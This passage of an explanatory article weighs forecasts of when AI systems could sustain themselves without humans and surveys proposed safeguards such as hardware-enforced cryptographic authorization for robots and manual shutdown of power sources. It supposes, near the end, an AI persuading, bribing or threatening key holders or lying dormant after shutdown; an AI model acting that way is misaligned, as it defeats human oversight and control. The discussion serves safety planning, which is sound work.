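Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans died. The AI systems would have to maintain power plants and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then into chips, and repair the robots doing all this. Current systems clearly can't do this. Cotra thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives that less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

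Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly software. She expects AI to take over AI research first and produce systems that learn physical skills from much less data. Lee puts more weight on hardware. He notes that a human hand has many touch sensors and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest.

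Chip making also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on what those workers know, and that a sufficiently capable system could rediscover it by experiment.

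Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work. The main shortage is of precision gears. Factories make about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year and a basic humanoid needs six, so present supply would allow at most 500,000 robots a year, even if no other product used these gearboxes.

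Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have learned to do most manual work. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Reaching 10 million would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These estimates leave out robots that build other robots, which could speed up production after the first waves.

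If the AI industry needs 30 million workers and each robot replaces one, replacing them all would take ten years at 3 million robots a year, or three years at 10 million. Specialized machines and robots that worked around the clock would shorten this, while breakdowns and competition from other buyers would lengthen it. Self-sufficiency by 2031 therefore looks unlikely unless robots improve very soon or AI finds a route that needs far fewer of them. Cotra takes the second possibility seriously and suggests that superintelligent systems might design microscopic machines that copy themselves. Forecasts for the late 2030s depend much more on how quickly the software improves.

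### Keeping the dependence on purpose

Even if machines learn to do all this work, people could design them to keep needing human permission. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that an AI system far more intelligent than any person would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher builds on their work and reasons that people don't have to outsmart such a system if the safeguards rely on limits it can't get around.

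One of his examples is a robot that, like the proposed AI chips, stops unless it regularly receives a cryptographic authorization from equipment that people control. The robot's hardware would enforce the check, so new software couldn't remove it. A 128-bit secret key for the authorization would have 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. A computer testing a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and greater intelligence wouldn't speed up random guessing.

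An AI system might still find a shortcut around many authorization schemes, because they rely on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have never proved to be. Physical barriers don't have this weakness. Gruetzemacher also proposes that people keep a way to shut down every large power source by hand that no hacker could override remotely, and that restarting one should require two people to prove their identity in person.

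Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI system could still persuade, bribe or threaten the people who hold the keys. The aim is to block attacks that are certain to work and leave only uncertain ones such as persuasion, which may fail or expose the system. He also warns that a shutdown might only make a hostile system dormant, so people would have to find and remove it before restoring power.

None of these measures is in place as a general safeguard, and Gruetzemacher describes his examples as incomplete. Experts would first have to list every condition that keeps recovery possible, and it isn't clear which organization could manage that task. Many of the measures would also have little effect unless most countries adopted them. Robots built without the authorization check would keep working when permission ran out, so a rule requiring the check would be easier to introduce while manufacturers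 make thousands of humanoids a year than after they make millions.
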